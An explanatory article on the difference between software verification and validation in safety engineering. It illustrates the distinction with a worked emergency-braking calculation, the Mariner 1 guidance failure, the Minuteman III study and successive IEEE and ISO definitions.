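# Software verification and software validation in safety engineering

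## The two questions and the terms they need

Software verification is checking that a product meets the requirements set for it. Software validation is checking that a product, or its requirements, serves the intended use. Engineers usually shorten these definitions to two questions, in a wording that goes back to the American engineer Barry Boehm. The verification question is "Are we building the product right?" and the validation question is "Are we building the right product?"

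The two questions sound alike, and people often treat "verification" and "validation" as synonyms. *Verification/Validation/Certification* (Tran, 1999) notes this confusion in papers and textbooks of the time. In an office program the confusion may only waste money, but it can get people killed in safety engineering, the branch of engineering that tries to keep machines from hurting people. This is because a program can pass every test its makers wrote and still steer a machine into someone.

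Much of the software at issue is embedded software, which runs inside a physical machine and senses or controls it, such as the program in a pacemaker, a lift or a car's brakes. Users and other affected people care about what the machine does, and very little about its program. A need is a change in the world that these people want, whether or not anyone has written it down. A requirement is a written statement of what the system or its software must do. A specification is narrower, because it states requirements only in terms of the inputs the software can observe and the outputs it can control. The intended use is the purpose, users and conditions that the makers intend the product for. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as a car closing on a stationary lorry too fast to stop.

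*Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by a US National Research Council committee, uses traffic lights to show why a need differs from a specification. People at a crossroads need cars not to crash into each other. The control software cannot observe a crash or directly prevent one. It receives signals from sensors and sends signals to lamps, so its specification can cover only those signals. Meeting the need also depends on assumptions about the surroundings, such as that a lamp changes when the signal arrives and that drivers stop at red. For a radiotherapy machine, the assumptions include that the patient lies still and that staff put the correct patient on the bed.

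The committee therefore split the case for trusting a system into two arguments. One runs from the code to the specification, and a computer could in principle check every step of it. The other runs from the specification, plus the assumptions, to the effect that people want. That one can't usually be fully formal, since somebody who knows the crossroads has to confirm that drivers there do stop at red. The split is close to the one between verification and validation. (The committee kept the word "requirement" for the effect in the world, following the software theorist Michael Jackson, and admitted that the usage is unconventional. Engineers more often use it for whatever the project has written down.)

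### A braking system, with numbers

Automatic emergency braking detects an imminent collision and applies a car's brakes without waiting for the driver. It is a good running example because regulators have published the need, the requirement and the assumptions together. The American rule is *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the eCFR, the online code of US federal regulations. The need, given in its purpose clause, is to reduce deaths and injuries from crashes in which drivers brake too little or not at all. One requirement is that the car must not hit the vehicle ahead in a set of track tests. The test conditions are in effect assumptions, and they include a dry, uniform, solid-paved surface and no rain or fog.

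Now take a much simpler system than any real one. Its engineers write a single requirement: brake fully as soon as an obstacle is within the car's stopping distance, which they calculate as

d = vt + v²/(2a)

In this formula, v is the car's speed, t is the delay between detecting the obstacle and the brakes taking hold, and a is the deceleration the brakes can achieve. The first term is the distance the car covers during the delay, and the second is the distance it then needs to stop. The engineers assume a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s². At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the car travels 4 metres during the delay and 25 metres while braking, so d is 29 metres.

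To verify the software, testers check that the code computes 29 metres and acts on it. They might give it a speed of 20 m/s and a steadily approaching simulated obstacle, confirm that it sends the brake command at 29 metres, then repeat the test at other speeds. Suppose the software passes every time.

On a wet road, the car can decelerate at only 4 m/s² and needs 4 + 50 = 54 metres to stop, but the software still brakes 29 metres from the obstacle. After the delay, the car has 25 metres left. It loses only half its kinetic energy over that distance and hits the obstacle at √200, or about 14 m/s (51 km/h). Driving more slowly doesn't fix the fault, because the software then brakes later too. Whatever its initial speed, the car hits the obstacle at about 71% of that speed.

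The code contains no errors. Repeating the tests would not reveal a problem, because testers check the code against the requirement, which includes the figure of 8 m/s². Only validation checks whether 8 m/s² fits the roads where the car will drive.

The example is simplified, but official tests of real systems do take place on surfaces with plenty of grip. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a consultation draft, reproduces a recent text of the United Nations regulation on emergency braking. The regulation defines a dry road with good adhesion as one that allows a deceleration of at least 9 m/s², or the most the vehicle's design permits if that is lower. The friction figure for the American test track, 1.02, is practically the same as the 1.017 in the UN text for the same reference tyre. The high grip is deliberate. OICA's *UN R152* (2021), an amendment proposed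 by the international carmakers' association, aimed to ensure that road grip would not limit braking performance during the test. This is reasonable for verification, because a test of whether a braking system works should not depend on the weather.

Regulators acknowledge this omission. The introduction to the original version of *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) states that the required performance "cannot be achieved in all conditions", and lists road adhesion and weather among the reasons. The IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, reports that automatic braking has cut police-reported rear-end crashes by 50% on the cars that have it, but that the benefit is smaller on wet or snowy roads.

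Besides grip, the formula assumes that the car detects the obstacle in time, which in many cars depends on a detector trained on example images. *Rained Out*, by the American motoring organisation AAA, describes driving cars with automatic braking at a stationary vehicle in simulated rain. At 35 mph (56 km/h), they hit it in a third of the runs. The simulated rain interfered with what the systems could detect, so the result reflects sensing more than tyre grip.

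The UN text also covers both a software specification and an effect in the world. When the system detects an imminent collision, it must send the brakes a demand for a deceleration of at least 5.0 m/s². This demand is an output of the software, and a tester can read it from a wire. Whether the car then slows at 5.0 m/s² depends on the tyres and the road, and on the wet road described above it would not. A separate table limits an effect in the world, the speed at which the car may strike its target. These limits apply only on dry roads and under a few other stated conditions.

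Two authorities can also turn the same need into different requirements. Under the 2020 UN text, a passenger car approaching a stationary one at 60 km/h may still hit it at up to 35 km/h. Under the American standard in the eCFR, the car must avoid contact at any test speed up to 80 km/h, even if the driver never brakes. The same car could meet the first requirement and fail the second, so calling it "verified" means little without naming the requirement.

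### Four combinations

Tran wrote that a system that meets its specification is not necessarily correct, "and vice versa", so the two checks can come out in all four combinations. The table illustrates each with the braking system. "Verified" means that the software would pass a thorough check against its requirement, and "valid" means that it serves the use its makers intend. The requirement (assume 8 m/s², so brake at 29 metres) and the car's speed (20 m/s) are the same throughout.

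| | What the code does | Intended use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified and valid | Brakes at 29 m | Dry roads only | Stops in time |
| Verified, not valid | Brakes at 29 m | Dry and wet roads | Hits the obstacle at 14 m/s in the wet |
| Not verified, but valid | Brakes at 54 m, because a programmer left the 2 out of the formula | Wet roads only | Stops in time |
| Neither | Brakes at 25 m, because a programmer forgot the delay | Dry and wet roads | Hits the obstacle at 8 m/s in the dry and 15 m/s in the wet |

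The first two rows have the same code and differ only in where the car drives, so nobody can judge whether software is valid by looking at the software alone.

In the third row, the software fails its requirement but the car stops safely. Leaving out the 2 doubles the braking term, and a wet road halves the deceleration, so the wrong formula gives exactly the right distance for a wet road at every speed. If a tester finds the mistake and has a programmer correct it, the car will crash. It is better to ask why the wrong formula worked, which leads back to the 8 m/s². The uncorrected product still shouldn't be trusted, because nobody chose the 54 metres and the next programmer to tidy the code may change that distance.

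If the engineers wrote 4 m/s² into the requirement and had the car brake at 54 metres everywhere, then on a dry road it would brake 25 metres sooner than it has to, or 1.25 seconds at this speed, perhaps with another car close behind. Needless braking is a hazard too. The American rules include a test for it, in which the car approaches a steel plate of the kind road crews lay over trenches and must not automatically brake hard. The UN regulation's drafters also worried that false alarms would encourage drivers to switch the system off. A valid requirement for mixed weather would have to take account of the available grip, which is much harder to specify than a single number.

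American regulators are still working on this balance. In its press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (24 November 2026), the US road safety agency NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for its automatic braking standard from September 2029 to September 2031. Almost all new light vehicles already have automatic braking, but in preliminary tests the 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. In the terms used here, those cars do not yet pass verification against the new requirement. The agency also asked for comments and data on false braking and on whether the rule is practicable. These questions belong to validation because they concern the requirement itself.

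### The V

Engineers often draw the development of a system as a letter V. They write increasingly detailed descriptions of what they will build as they move down the left arm, then write the code at the bottom. They test increasingly large pieces of the system as they move up the right arm, checking each piece against the description at the same height on the left. For the braking system, the levels might look like this, from top to bottom:

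| Left arm: what engineers write | Right arm: what they test against it |
|---|---|
| The need and the intended use: fewer crashes, on these roads, in this weather | The finished car in the traffic and weather it will meet |
| The system requirement: stop before the obstacle | The whole car on a test track |
| The software specification: given these sensor signals, send this brake command | The software connected to the sensors and brakes |
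| The design of each part, such as the function that computes d | That function alone: enter 20, 0.2 and 8, and expect 29 |

The lower three rows are mostly verification, and the top right-hand corner is validation. Leaving validation until the end of development would be a poor plan for the braking system, although Tran wrote that it usually takes place then, and it also comes last if the picture is read as a timetable. The fault is in the second line of the left-hand column, or in the assumption behind it, so the engineers would write, test and assemble everything below that line before the fault showed up on a wet road.

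Validation also happens on the left arm, before any code exists. In *Requirements Validation*, lecture slides for students at the Rochester Institute of Technology, Kuehl and Hawker describe it as checking whether the requirements correctly capture the goals, needs and constraints of the system's stakeholders. NASA's *SWE-055*, an entry in the agency's software engineering handbook, makes project managers responsible for validating requirements and suggests ways to do it. Several need no working software, such as writing an account of how people will operate the system, sketching its behaviour on paper, or going through the draft with customers and safety specialists. Boehm's *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering* also calls for validation throughout a project, listing "perform continuous validation" as the second principle.

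On the braking project, left-arm validation could be as simple as a meeting in which a brake engineer reads "a = 8 m/s²" in the draft and asks what happens when it rains. Correcting the figure at that stage requires some rewriting and probably some discussion. NASA gives the usual reason for checking early, that an error in the requirements causes far more rework when it is found late. The handbook also warns against confusing managing requirements with validating them. A team can number every requirement, track each version and link them all to tests, and still have a deceleration figure that is wrong for a wet road.

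A successful validation applies only to the intended use it considered. Suppose the makers designed the car for a desert country, where 8 m/s² was a fair assumption, and now want to sell it in a rainy one. The code and the requirement are the same, so the verification results still hold. The intended use has changed, though, so the engineers have to validate the requirement again.

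## How the two terms arose in missile, space and embedded software

Verification and validation became a named engineering method in American missile and space projects, where a single programming mistake could destroy a rocket. Wallace and Fujii (1989), in *Software Verification and Validation*, a guide from the American standards institute NIST, traced the method to a requirement the Air Force introduced after one accident. In 1961, they wrote, the guidance software of an Atlas booster used incorrect radar data to steer because a programmer had misused a hyphen, and NASA lost a Mariner spacecraft as a result. The Air Force then required an independent review of the guidance equations, and of the code written from them, for all later mission-critical space launches.

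### Mariner 1

Mariner 1, the first American attempt to reach another planet, lifted off for Venus on 22 July 1962, not in 1961. According to NASA's anniversary article *60 Years Ago*, engineers were still redesigning the spacecraft in the summer of 1961 to fit a smaller rocket. The rocket veered off course, and 293 seconds after liftoff the range safety officer, who has to keep stray rockets away from people, sent the command to destroy it. An equation was missing a bar over the letter R. NASA now expressly denies that the missing mark was a hyphen, both in that article and on its current mission page, *Mariner 1*.

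A bar over a symbol commonly marks an average. *Mariner I* (1989), Neumann's post to an online forum on computer risks, quotes the historian Paul Ceruzzi's explanation of what this bar was for. Two radar systems guided the Atlas. One measured its velocity, and the other measured its distance and angle from an antenna near the launch site. A computer on the ground processed the signals and sent back steering commands. The two systems' timings differed by 43 milliseconds, and correcting for this difference required an averaged velocity from the tracking radar. Without the bar, the equation used the raw velocity.

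Take an invented example in which a rocket climbs at a steady 1,000 metres per second and four raw speed readings are 1,012, 989, 1,006 and 993. Their average is 1,000, so a computer that steers by the average makes no correction, while one that reacts to each raw reading makes four. On Mariner 1, the rocket's equipment for the velocity radar failed during the launch. The tracking radar's data could have been enough on their own, but the computer misinterpreted them as showing wild changes in speed, and its unnecessary corrections made the rocket swerve.

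The accounts still disagree about where the mark was missing. Ceruzzi wrote that the handwritten guidance equations lacked it, and he cited interviews with two people. One was a General Jack Albert, presumably the Major J. G. Albert listed as the Air Force's launch vehicle director in NASA's *Mariner Spacecraft* (1962), a press release from the month after the accident. *Mariner 1*, an older NASA page, instead reports that the official review board found a hyphen had been left out of the coded instructions in the data-editing program. The press release supports Ceruzzi a little, because it describes the remedy as a revision of the "data editing equation", which was meant to keep faulty data out of the guidance equipment. But a press officer could easily have used "equation" loosely, so the wording doesn't settle the question.

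Where the bar was lost matters because it determines which check would have caught the fault. If a programmer dropped it while coding, carefully comparing the code with the equations would have revealed the error, which is verification. If the equations already lacked the bar, the code would have passed that comparison. Somebody who understood the guidance design would have had to read the equations and ask why the velocity wasn't averaged. That would have been validation for the programmers, who had received the equations as requirements, but verification for the analysts, who would have been checking their own paperwork against the average they had meant to use.

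A simulated launch with the velocity signal switched off would probably have exposed the fault in either case. The same program had already guided several of NASA's Ranger Moon probes without harm. Nicks (1985), who was NASA's director of lunar and planetary programmes at the time, explained in *Far Travelers* that radio guidance had not failed on those flights, so nothing had depended on the faulty part of the equation. He also blamed a hyphen for the fault.

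The Air Force's rule, as Wallace and Fujii described it, was a sensible response, because reviewers who examine both the equations and the code can find a fault in either. But they cite no order or other document for the rule, and the rest of the story contains mistakes, so the claim that a whole method came from one accident deserves some caution.

### The Minuteman III study

A decade later, the Air Force was still worried about how it validated software for missiles, spacecraft and aircraft. It commissioned Autonetics to study a recent project, the Minuteman III nuclear missile software, which the company had written itself. Even so, the conclusions of the resulting report, *Software Validation Study* (Brosius, 1973), are unflattering.

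D. Bruce Brosius, an engineer there, spent the second half of 1972 collecting his colleagues' files, mostly meeting minutes and internal letters. He also interviewed them, since parts of the work had left no written record. He listed about 40 significant changes, problems and additions to the software, then picked 13 and traced each from the original source of the requirement to the delivered program. He chose some of them because verification had missed an error, so the sample can't show how common any problem was, but it does show how requirements and tests came about in practice, which an official procedure might not.

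No Minuteman III test flight had been aborted because of a software error, but Brosius called the testing of the program "relatively unstructured, undisciplined, immeasurable, and marginally adequate for even current needs". In the early years the programmers planned their own tests, and they considered a program ready once it had got through the whole test procedure once. The main guidance functions went through the same tests repeatedly, but nobody had specific assurance that the tests had exercised every branch of the code.

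Brosius attributed part of this to attitude. Autonetics also built the guidance hardware, and Minuteman was a large share of its business, so its engineers wanted to "make the system work", where others might have been content to "meet the contractual requirements". In present terms, the first attitude is closer to validation and the second to verification. The engineers' attitude had served the missile well, but it led them to test mostly at the level of the whole system or its large parts. Brosius called such testing a luxury that future projects might not have, and thought it a very inefficient way to find mistakes in a program's structure.

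Despite the study's title, his list of testing terms doesn't define validation. It defines verification as testing "designed specifically to assure that the software product satisfies its performance requirements". He placed verification between checkout, the programmer's own debugging, and demonstration, which shows the program working as a condition of delivery. He used "validation" loosely for the testing of programs in general. He came closer to the modern sense when he wrote about testing the engineers' tools, where "validate" included asking whether a tool suited its job. The "Definition of Terms" section is a list of abbreviations that expands V&V as "Validation and Verification" without explaining either word.

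His definition of verification depends on somebody knowing the requirements, which turned out to be hard. The missile's ground program, which ran while the missile waited in its silo, had a formal requirements document. The document left out some requirements that the programmers had worked to, and it was awkward to change because it was part of a contract. The programmers had hardly ever used it. They learned what to write from older versions of the program, meetings and conversations with other engineers, and they had usually written the code before the document came out. To have something to test against, the engineers wrote a second requirements document after the program existed.

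That document mixed requirements for the system with details of how the program worked. A program will meet any requirement copied from it. Tests against such a requirement may reveal a mistake in the code or the copying, but they are little evidence that the program does what anyone needs.

Even a genuine requirement can be written at several levels of detail. For the missile's guidance platform, the top-level requirement would be to align it to a certain accuracy within a certain time. The document Brosius studied went one level down and listed the steps: turn the gyrocompass by a set amount, select a particular level detector, turn the platform at its maximum rate. A still lower level would have described flags and branch points in the program. Brosius found that tests at the higher levels are good at showing whether a function works but bad at finding subtle programming errors, two of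 which had survived considerable testing. Tests at the lowest level are good at finding such errors but bad at showing whether the function works. He also concluded that program details were "as much 'requirements' as system functions", which is the same difficulty as with Mariner's equations. Whether a check counts as verification or validation depends on which document the engineers treat as the requirement.

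### Definitions from simulation

The missile's flight program needed a different approach because it carried out one continuous mission. The engineers simulated five flights designed to span the range of possible missions, and analysed the results. They deliberately made the simulated missile behave slightly abnormally. Such tests are reliable only if the simulator is accurate, so the simulator has to be checked too.

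By then, people who built computer simulations had developed their own vocabulary for this, which at first was no more settled than the missile engineers'. Thomas Naylor and J. M. Finger's 1967 paper *Verification of Computer Simulation Models* proposed three steps: start from plausible assumptions about the real system, test those assumptions against data where possible, and compare the model's predictions with the real system's behavior. Almost all of this would now be called validation.

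George Fishman and Philip Kiviat made the modern distinction a year later. They defined verification as establishing whether a simulation model behaves as the experimenter intends, and validation as testing whether its behaviour agrees with that of the real system. Suppose engineers simulate the car from the braking example on a wet road. They verify the simulation by checking that it gives a stopping distance of 54 metres when the deceleration is 4 m/s². They validate it by braking a real car on a wet road and comparing its stopping distance with the simulated one.

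The distinction between verification and validation is easier to draw in simulation than in missile guidance. A simulation's makers can compare it with the thing it imitates. A guidance program has no original to compare it with, so whoever validates it must first find out what it has to do and under what conditions.

### From practice to rules

Meanwhile the armed forces were turning the practice into regulations. Wallace and Fujii listed the main American ones from 1970 onwards, starting with a mandatory Air Force programme to certify the design of nuclear weapon software. An Air Force regulation of 1975 governed the purchase of major embedded computer systems, and a Navy standard for weapon software followed in 1978. The Air Force also issued guidebooks on verification, validation and certification for its software contract managers. Nuclear power and other civilian industries took up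 the method in the 1980s, when federal and IEEE standards gave the two words their classic definitions. In 1989 the Food and Drug Administration was still deciding how to apply it to medical devices.

Wallace and Fujii gave a practical reason for this paperwork. Managers who wanted to buy verification and validation from a contractor needed a description of the work to put in the contract and a way to monitor it afterwards. This fits what Brosius had noticed on Minuteman. An attitude of making the system work may be enough when one company builds most of it, but a customer can't easily specify that attitude in a contract.

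The rules did little to keep the two terms distinct. Wallace and Fujii treated "V&V" as a single activity meant to determine that the software performs its intended functions correctly, ensure that it performs no unintended ones, and measure its quality and reliability. The second aim requires more than running a test for each requirement, since a program can meet every requirement and also do something nobody asked for. This matters in missile software, for which Brosius had needed separate abbreviations for "inadvertent launch" and "unauthorized launch". A National Research Council committee defined the two terms separately in *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), but observed that practitioners no longer tried to classify their work as one or the other.

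### Independent verification and validation

In response to Mariner 1, the Air Force reportedly also decided that someone other than the developers should do the checking. Engineers call this independent verification and validation, or IV&V. By the late 1980s, an Air Force pamphlet on IV&V covered any system that could cause death, severe injury or illness, the loss of the system, or more than $550,000 in equipment damage.

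An outsider is more likely to notice what the developers take for granted. But an independent reviewer doesn't necessarily know the right requirement, so it mattered that the Air Force's reviewers had to examine the equations as well as the code.

The National Research Council committee called independence the most misunderstood feature of IV&V and divided it into three kinds. Technical independence means the checkers took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem and, where practical, use their own tools. If they have to share the developers' tools, they should test those tools separately, because a faulty tool could hide the same error from both teams. Managerial independence means the checkers belong to a different organisation from the developers and decide for themselves what to examine, how, and which problems to pursue. Financial independence means somebody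 outside the project controls the checkers' budget, so a project short of money can't cut back the checks to save money.

The committee found four arrangements in common use. In the table, the "prime integrator" is the customer or contractor that manages the development of the whole system. "Embedded" refers to the team's position, not to embedded software.

| Form | Who does the checking | Independence | Strength or weakness |
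|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A contractor or another team, reporting to a part of the customer's organisation not directly involved in the development | Technical, managerial and financial | The checkers are free of the developers' influence |
| Modified | A separate company under the same prime integrator as the developers | Some technical and managerial | Direction and money come from the people who manage the development |
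| Internal | The developers' own company, at a different level of management | A degree of technical and managerial | The staff know the system and cost less, but share the company's culture and commercial pressures |
| Embedded | The developers' own company, under the same managers | None, strictly speaking | Feedback is quick, but the team may go along with the group's mistakes |

The US Navy used the classical form for its Trident submarines, with one naval laboratory developing the software and another checking it. Minuteman's ground program was nearer the bottom of the table. Autonetics had gradually taken verification away from the programmers, partly from a feeling that independence would help and partly so that tests could be planned during programming. It first set up a separate unit, but the staff were inexperienced and relied heavily on the programmers. The company disbanded the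 unit in 1970, when work and money ran short. Later, system engineers in the software organisation designed the tests and judged the results. Many of them had also written the requirements document, and they used the same test equipment as the programmers.

The failed unit illustrates a difficulty with independence. Wallace and Fujii wanted checkers to be unbiased and also to understand the engineering thoroughly, but the people who understand a system best are often those who built it. The Air Force told the National Research Council committee of another difficulty, that the further a checking team was from the developers' daily work, the longer its findings took to reach them. The Air Force was nevertheless convinced that independent teams had found errors that everyone else would have missed, and that their mere presence made developers more careful. The committee reported this experience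 without error counts. Wallace and Fujii looked for firmer evidence in two cost studies and concluded that finding errors early saves more than the checking costs.

For the Shuttle, NASA combined two of the forms. Each contractor that developed software had an internal team. IBM's, for example, reported to a different part of the company from its programmers. Two outside companies, Intermetrics and Smith Advanced Technology, provided the modified form and reported to NASA at the same level as the developers. Neither arrangement gave full independence. The safety office at the Johnson Space Center was more independent in one respect, because it reported to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle programme, but the programme paid for part of its checking. Intermetrics concentrated on the software for ascent and descent. It occasionally looked at other parts, but only after the programme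 had identified them as pressing.

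## The classic definitions and where they disagree

Between 1979 and 1990, American engineers and standards committees wrote several definitions of verification and validation. Most of them define verification as comparing a product with something the project has already written down. They differ on validation, which some define as comparing the finished software with its written requirements and others as comparing it with the needs behind those requirements. A program can therefore be valid by one definition and invalid by another.

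Boehm set out his two questions in a conference paper, *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications* (1979), and again in a magazine article, *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984). The National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) published FIPS 101, *Guideline for Lifecycle Validation, Verification, and Testing of Computer Software* (1983), for US federal agencies. In the same year the IEEE, a professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, issued a software glossary, IEEE 729. IEEE 1012, its standard for verification and validation plans, used the glossary's definitions (IEEE, 1986). A new glossary, IEEE 610.12, changed them in 1990, and the 2004 edition of IEEE 1012 included the changed definitions next to longer ones (IEEE, 2005). The IEEE published the current edition, IEEE 1012-2024, in August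 2025 (IEEE, 2025).

The usual international reference is ISO 9000, a vocabulary for quality management. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, a standard on system life cycles, uses the ISO 9000 definitions. The table paraphrases all of these definitions.

| Year | Where | Verification | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979, 1984 | Boehm | Are we building the product right? | Are we building the right product? |
| 1983 | FIPS 101, overview | Each phase's product is complete and consistent, in itself and with the products of other phases | The final program is correct with respect to the software requirements |
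| 1983 | FIPS 101, glossary | The software is consistent, complete and correct at each stage and between stages | The final program is correct with respect to user needs and requirements |
| 1983 | IEEE 729, reused in IEEE 1012-1986 | The products of a phase fulfil the requirements set in the previous phase | The software, at the end of development, complies with the software requirements |
| 1990 | IEEE 610.12 | The products of a phase satisfy the conditions set at its start | The system or component, during or at the end of development, satisfies specified requirements |
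| 2004 | IEEE 1012-2004, longer versions | The software and its documents conform to requirements and standards, and each activity is complete | The software satisfies the system requirements that apply to it, solves the right problem, and satisfies its intended use and user needs |
| 2015, 2023 | ISO 9000 and ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 | Objective evidence confirms that specified requirements have been fulfilled | Objective evidence confirms that the requirements for a specific intended use have been fulfilled |
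| 2024 | IEEE 1012-2024, summary | The products of an activity conform to that activity's requirements | The product satisfies its intended use and user needs |

(IEEE's summary of the 2024 edition gives both aims without labelling them. The table sorts them as the 2004 edition did.)

### A wrong requirement can pass both checks

Under the IEEE definitions of 1983, verification compares the product of each development stage with that of the stage before, so reviewers check the design against the requirements and then the code against the design. Validation comes at the end, when testers compare the finished software with the software requirements and ignore the documents in between.

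This last comparison can catch errors that the earlier checks miss. Suppose the requirement is to brake as soon as the obstacle is within 29 metres, and the designers decide that the software will check the distance ten times a second. A reviewer could easily accept that design, and the programmers could follow it exactly. But at 20 m/s the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the software might not brake until the obstacle is 27 metres away. Testing the finished program against the original requirement could reveal the delay.

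Neither comparison can reveal a mistake in the requirement itself. The braking software that assumes a deceleration of 8 m/s² is valid under the 1983 IEEE definition, even though the car hits the obstacle on a wet road. It isn't valid under Boehm's question, because a car that stops in time only on dry roads is the wrong product for people who also drive in the rain.

FIPS 101 contains both definitions of validation. Its overview defines validation by the software requirements alone, while its glossary adds user needs, so the braking software passes under the first definition but fails under the second.

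The 2004 edition of IEEE 1012 has the same problem under a single heading, where it gives two definitions of validation. Definition (A), from the 1990 glossary, compares a system with "specified requirements". In definition (B), IEEE added that the software must "solve the right problem", for example by modelling physical laws correctly and using the proper system assumptions. A deceleration of 8 m/s² is not a proper assumption for a wet road, so the software passes (A) and fails (B). A buyer who reads that a product has been "validated" under this standard would benefit from knowing which definition the supplier used.

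The older definitions also draw the boundary of verification differently. In the overview of FIPS 101, verification means checking that the project's products are complete and consistent with one another, and checking the final program against its requirements counts as validation. The same check would be verification under Boehm's first question. A validation report from the 1980s may therefore contain only what an engineer would now call verification results.

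### What the 1986 standard required

IEEE 1012-1986 covered wrong requirements more fully than its definition of validation suggests. For critical software, meaning software whose failure could affect safety or cause large financial or social losses, it required checkers to read the early documents describing the proposed system and "determine if proposed concept satisfies user needs". They had to do this before anyone wrote the software requirements. Once those existed, the checkers had to assess how well the requirements satisfied the objectives of the whole system.

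Either task could have caught the 8 m/s². But neither fits the standard's own definition of validation, which applies only to software at the end of development. The standard simply called them "V&V tasks". For software that wasn't critical, it recommended them but didn't require them.

There is also a reasonable case for the narrow definition. A company that writes software under contract can more easily promise to meet the contract's requirements than to meet needs the customer hasn't told it about. The customer's engineers may also be better placed to judge whether 8 m/s² is a sensible figure. If they check it, the narrow definition does no harm. The danger is that the software company assumes the customer has checked the requirement, while the customer takes "validated" to mean that the company has.

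Some engineers went further and held that requirements are correct by definition, so programmers should not question them. *Software Requirements* says this view was losing adherents with experience. Engineers who held it treated a bare statement of need and a detailed description of a subroutine as the same kind of thing, and the systems they built tended to be seriously deficient.

### How "intended use" entered the standards

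By 1983, the glossary of FIPS 101, a federal guideline, included the idea that validation concerns users' needs. The federal government later adopted IEEE 1012-1986 as a second guideline, FIPS 132. Together, the two guidelines contained three definitions of "validation", only one of which mentioned needs.

Under the 1990 glossary, engineers could now validate software "during or at the end of the development process", so they could start before it was finished. They still had to compare it with specified requirements. As late as 1996, NIST wrote in the summary of a report on health care software that verification and validation help determine whether developers have implemented the software requirements correctly and completely, and whether those requirements can be traced to the system requirements. NIST did not mention in the summary whether the requirements suit the patients or staff.

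The phrase "intended use and user needs" was in IEEE 1012 by the 1998 edition, and IEEE's summaries of every later edition repeat it. According to its own text, the 2004 edition, which contains the long definition in the table, made only minor changes to the 1998 edition, so the shift happened in the 1990s.

The same two people helped lead the working group for both the 1986 and the 2004 editions, so the difference between the editions did not come from a new generation of committee members. Roger Fujii, who co-wrote the NIST guide that traced the method back to Mariner, chaired the group both times. His co-author Dolores Wallace was secretary for the first edition and vice chair for the second.

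The wording most likely came from ISO, whose 1994 quality vocabulary, the forerunner of ISO 9000, already defined validation in terms of a specific intended use. In 1995 ISO and its sister body, the IEC, published a standard for software life cycles, ISO/IEC 12207. The IEEE committee set out to conform to that standard, which gave it a strong incentive to use the same definitions.

The committee also came to look further beyond the software. The 1986 foreword had already recommended that checkers consider the whole system, including hardware and operators. The 2004 edition required them to determine whether the software correctly accounted for natural phenomena, physical laws and the full range of operating conditions, and to make sure that an operator's incorrect input could not put the system into a dangerous state. For a braking system, these conditions include rain, so checking the software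 against a requirement that leaves out the weather would hardly be enough. The standard's title also expanded, from software alone to systems and software in 2012, and to hardware as well in 2016.

ISO's definition of validation still compares the product with "requirements", but ISO 9000 uses that word more broadly than most engineers do. It counts a need or expectation as a requirement if it is stated, obligatory or generally implied. Only a "specified" requirement has to be stated, and the word "specified" appears in the definition of verification, not validation. In ISO's sense, a car's ability to stop in the rain is a requirement even if nobody has written it down. An engineer who doesn't know this could easily take validation to be a second comparison with the same specification.

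### Three contrasts in one pair of words

The definitions are hard to reconcile because they combine three separate contrasts: whether people compare the product with its written requirements or with its users' needs, whether they do so during development or at the end, and whether they examine a document or a running system. The 1983 IEEE definitions place validation at the end of development, while Boehm's questions differ only in what the product is compared with.

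The table takes five checks that engineers might make on the braking system and labels each by both sets of definitions.

| Check | Compared with | When | What they examine | IEEE, 1983 | Boehm's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers compare the design with the requirement | Requirement | During | Document | Verification | Verification |
| Testers confirm that the finished software brakes at 29 metres | Requirement | End | Running system | Validation | Verification |
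| A brake engineer reads "8 m/s²" in the draft requirement and brings up rain | Need | During | Document | Verification if an earlier document mentions rain, otherwise neither | Validation |
| Engineers try a rough prototype on a wet test track before settling the requirement | Need | During | Running system | Neither | Validation |
| Engineers drive the finished car on wet roads | Need | End | Running system | Neither, because the software requirement doesn't mention wet roads | Validation |

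The two sets of definitions fully agree only about the design review. The test of the finished software is verification under one set and validation under the other, and the IEEE definitions may have no term for the three checks that could expose the wrong figure.

Of the three contrasts, the standard of comparison matters most for safety. Engineers who take 8 m/s² as given can miss the fault whether they read documents or run the system, and whether they do so early or late. Timing mostly affects the cost of fixing the fault. The later definitions reflect this. By 2004, IEEE called for validation evidence at the end of every life cycle activity, so the two words no longer distinguished an early check from a late one.

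### Boehm's advice

Boehm's 1979 and 1984 papers are both about verifying and validating specifications, which come before the code. According to the summary of the 1984 article, the aim was to find and resolve problems early, when they are relatively easy to handle.

Boehm proposed that a good specification should be complete, consistent, feasible and testable. In his paper on seven principles, he contrasted untestable requirements with testable versions. "Accuracy shall be sufficient to support mission planning" became a limit on the error in a spacecraft's position, 50 feet along its orbit and 20 feet to the side. A demand for "real-time response" to queries became 2 seconds, 10 seconds or 2 minutes, depending on the type of query. Rewriting requirements this way forces people to make decisions they would otherwise postpone and exposes disagreements that vague wording hides.

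The advice was already old. In *Software Engineering* (1979), Boehm quoted a 1961 paper by W. A. Hosier that warned against requirements such as "The program shall satisfactorily process all input traffic presented to it." Boehm compared Hosier's lessons with 50 term papers in which his students described recent software projects around Los Angeles. In about half of the experiences, people had still not learned the lessons. One student reported that the team had written its specification after finishing the program, much as the Minuteman engineers had done.

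A testable requirement can still be wrong. "Brake at 29 metres" is easy to test, and people may be less likely to question it because the number is precise. It is also consistent and feasible, so it meets three of Boehm's four criteria. A reviewer could object only on the fourth, completeness, and only if they knew that the car would be used in the rain.

For this reason, he also advised getting users to look at the system early. He recommended drafting the user's manual during design, so that users could see in their own terms what the system would do for them and what it would require them to do. He thought prototypes were better still. He also wanted reviewers to receive specifications between a week and a month before the review meeting, with briefings in the meantime. He disliked reviews in which they received a huge stack of paper at nine in the morning and had to identify and resolve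 every problem by half past five.

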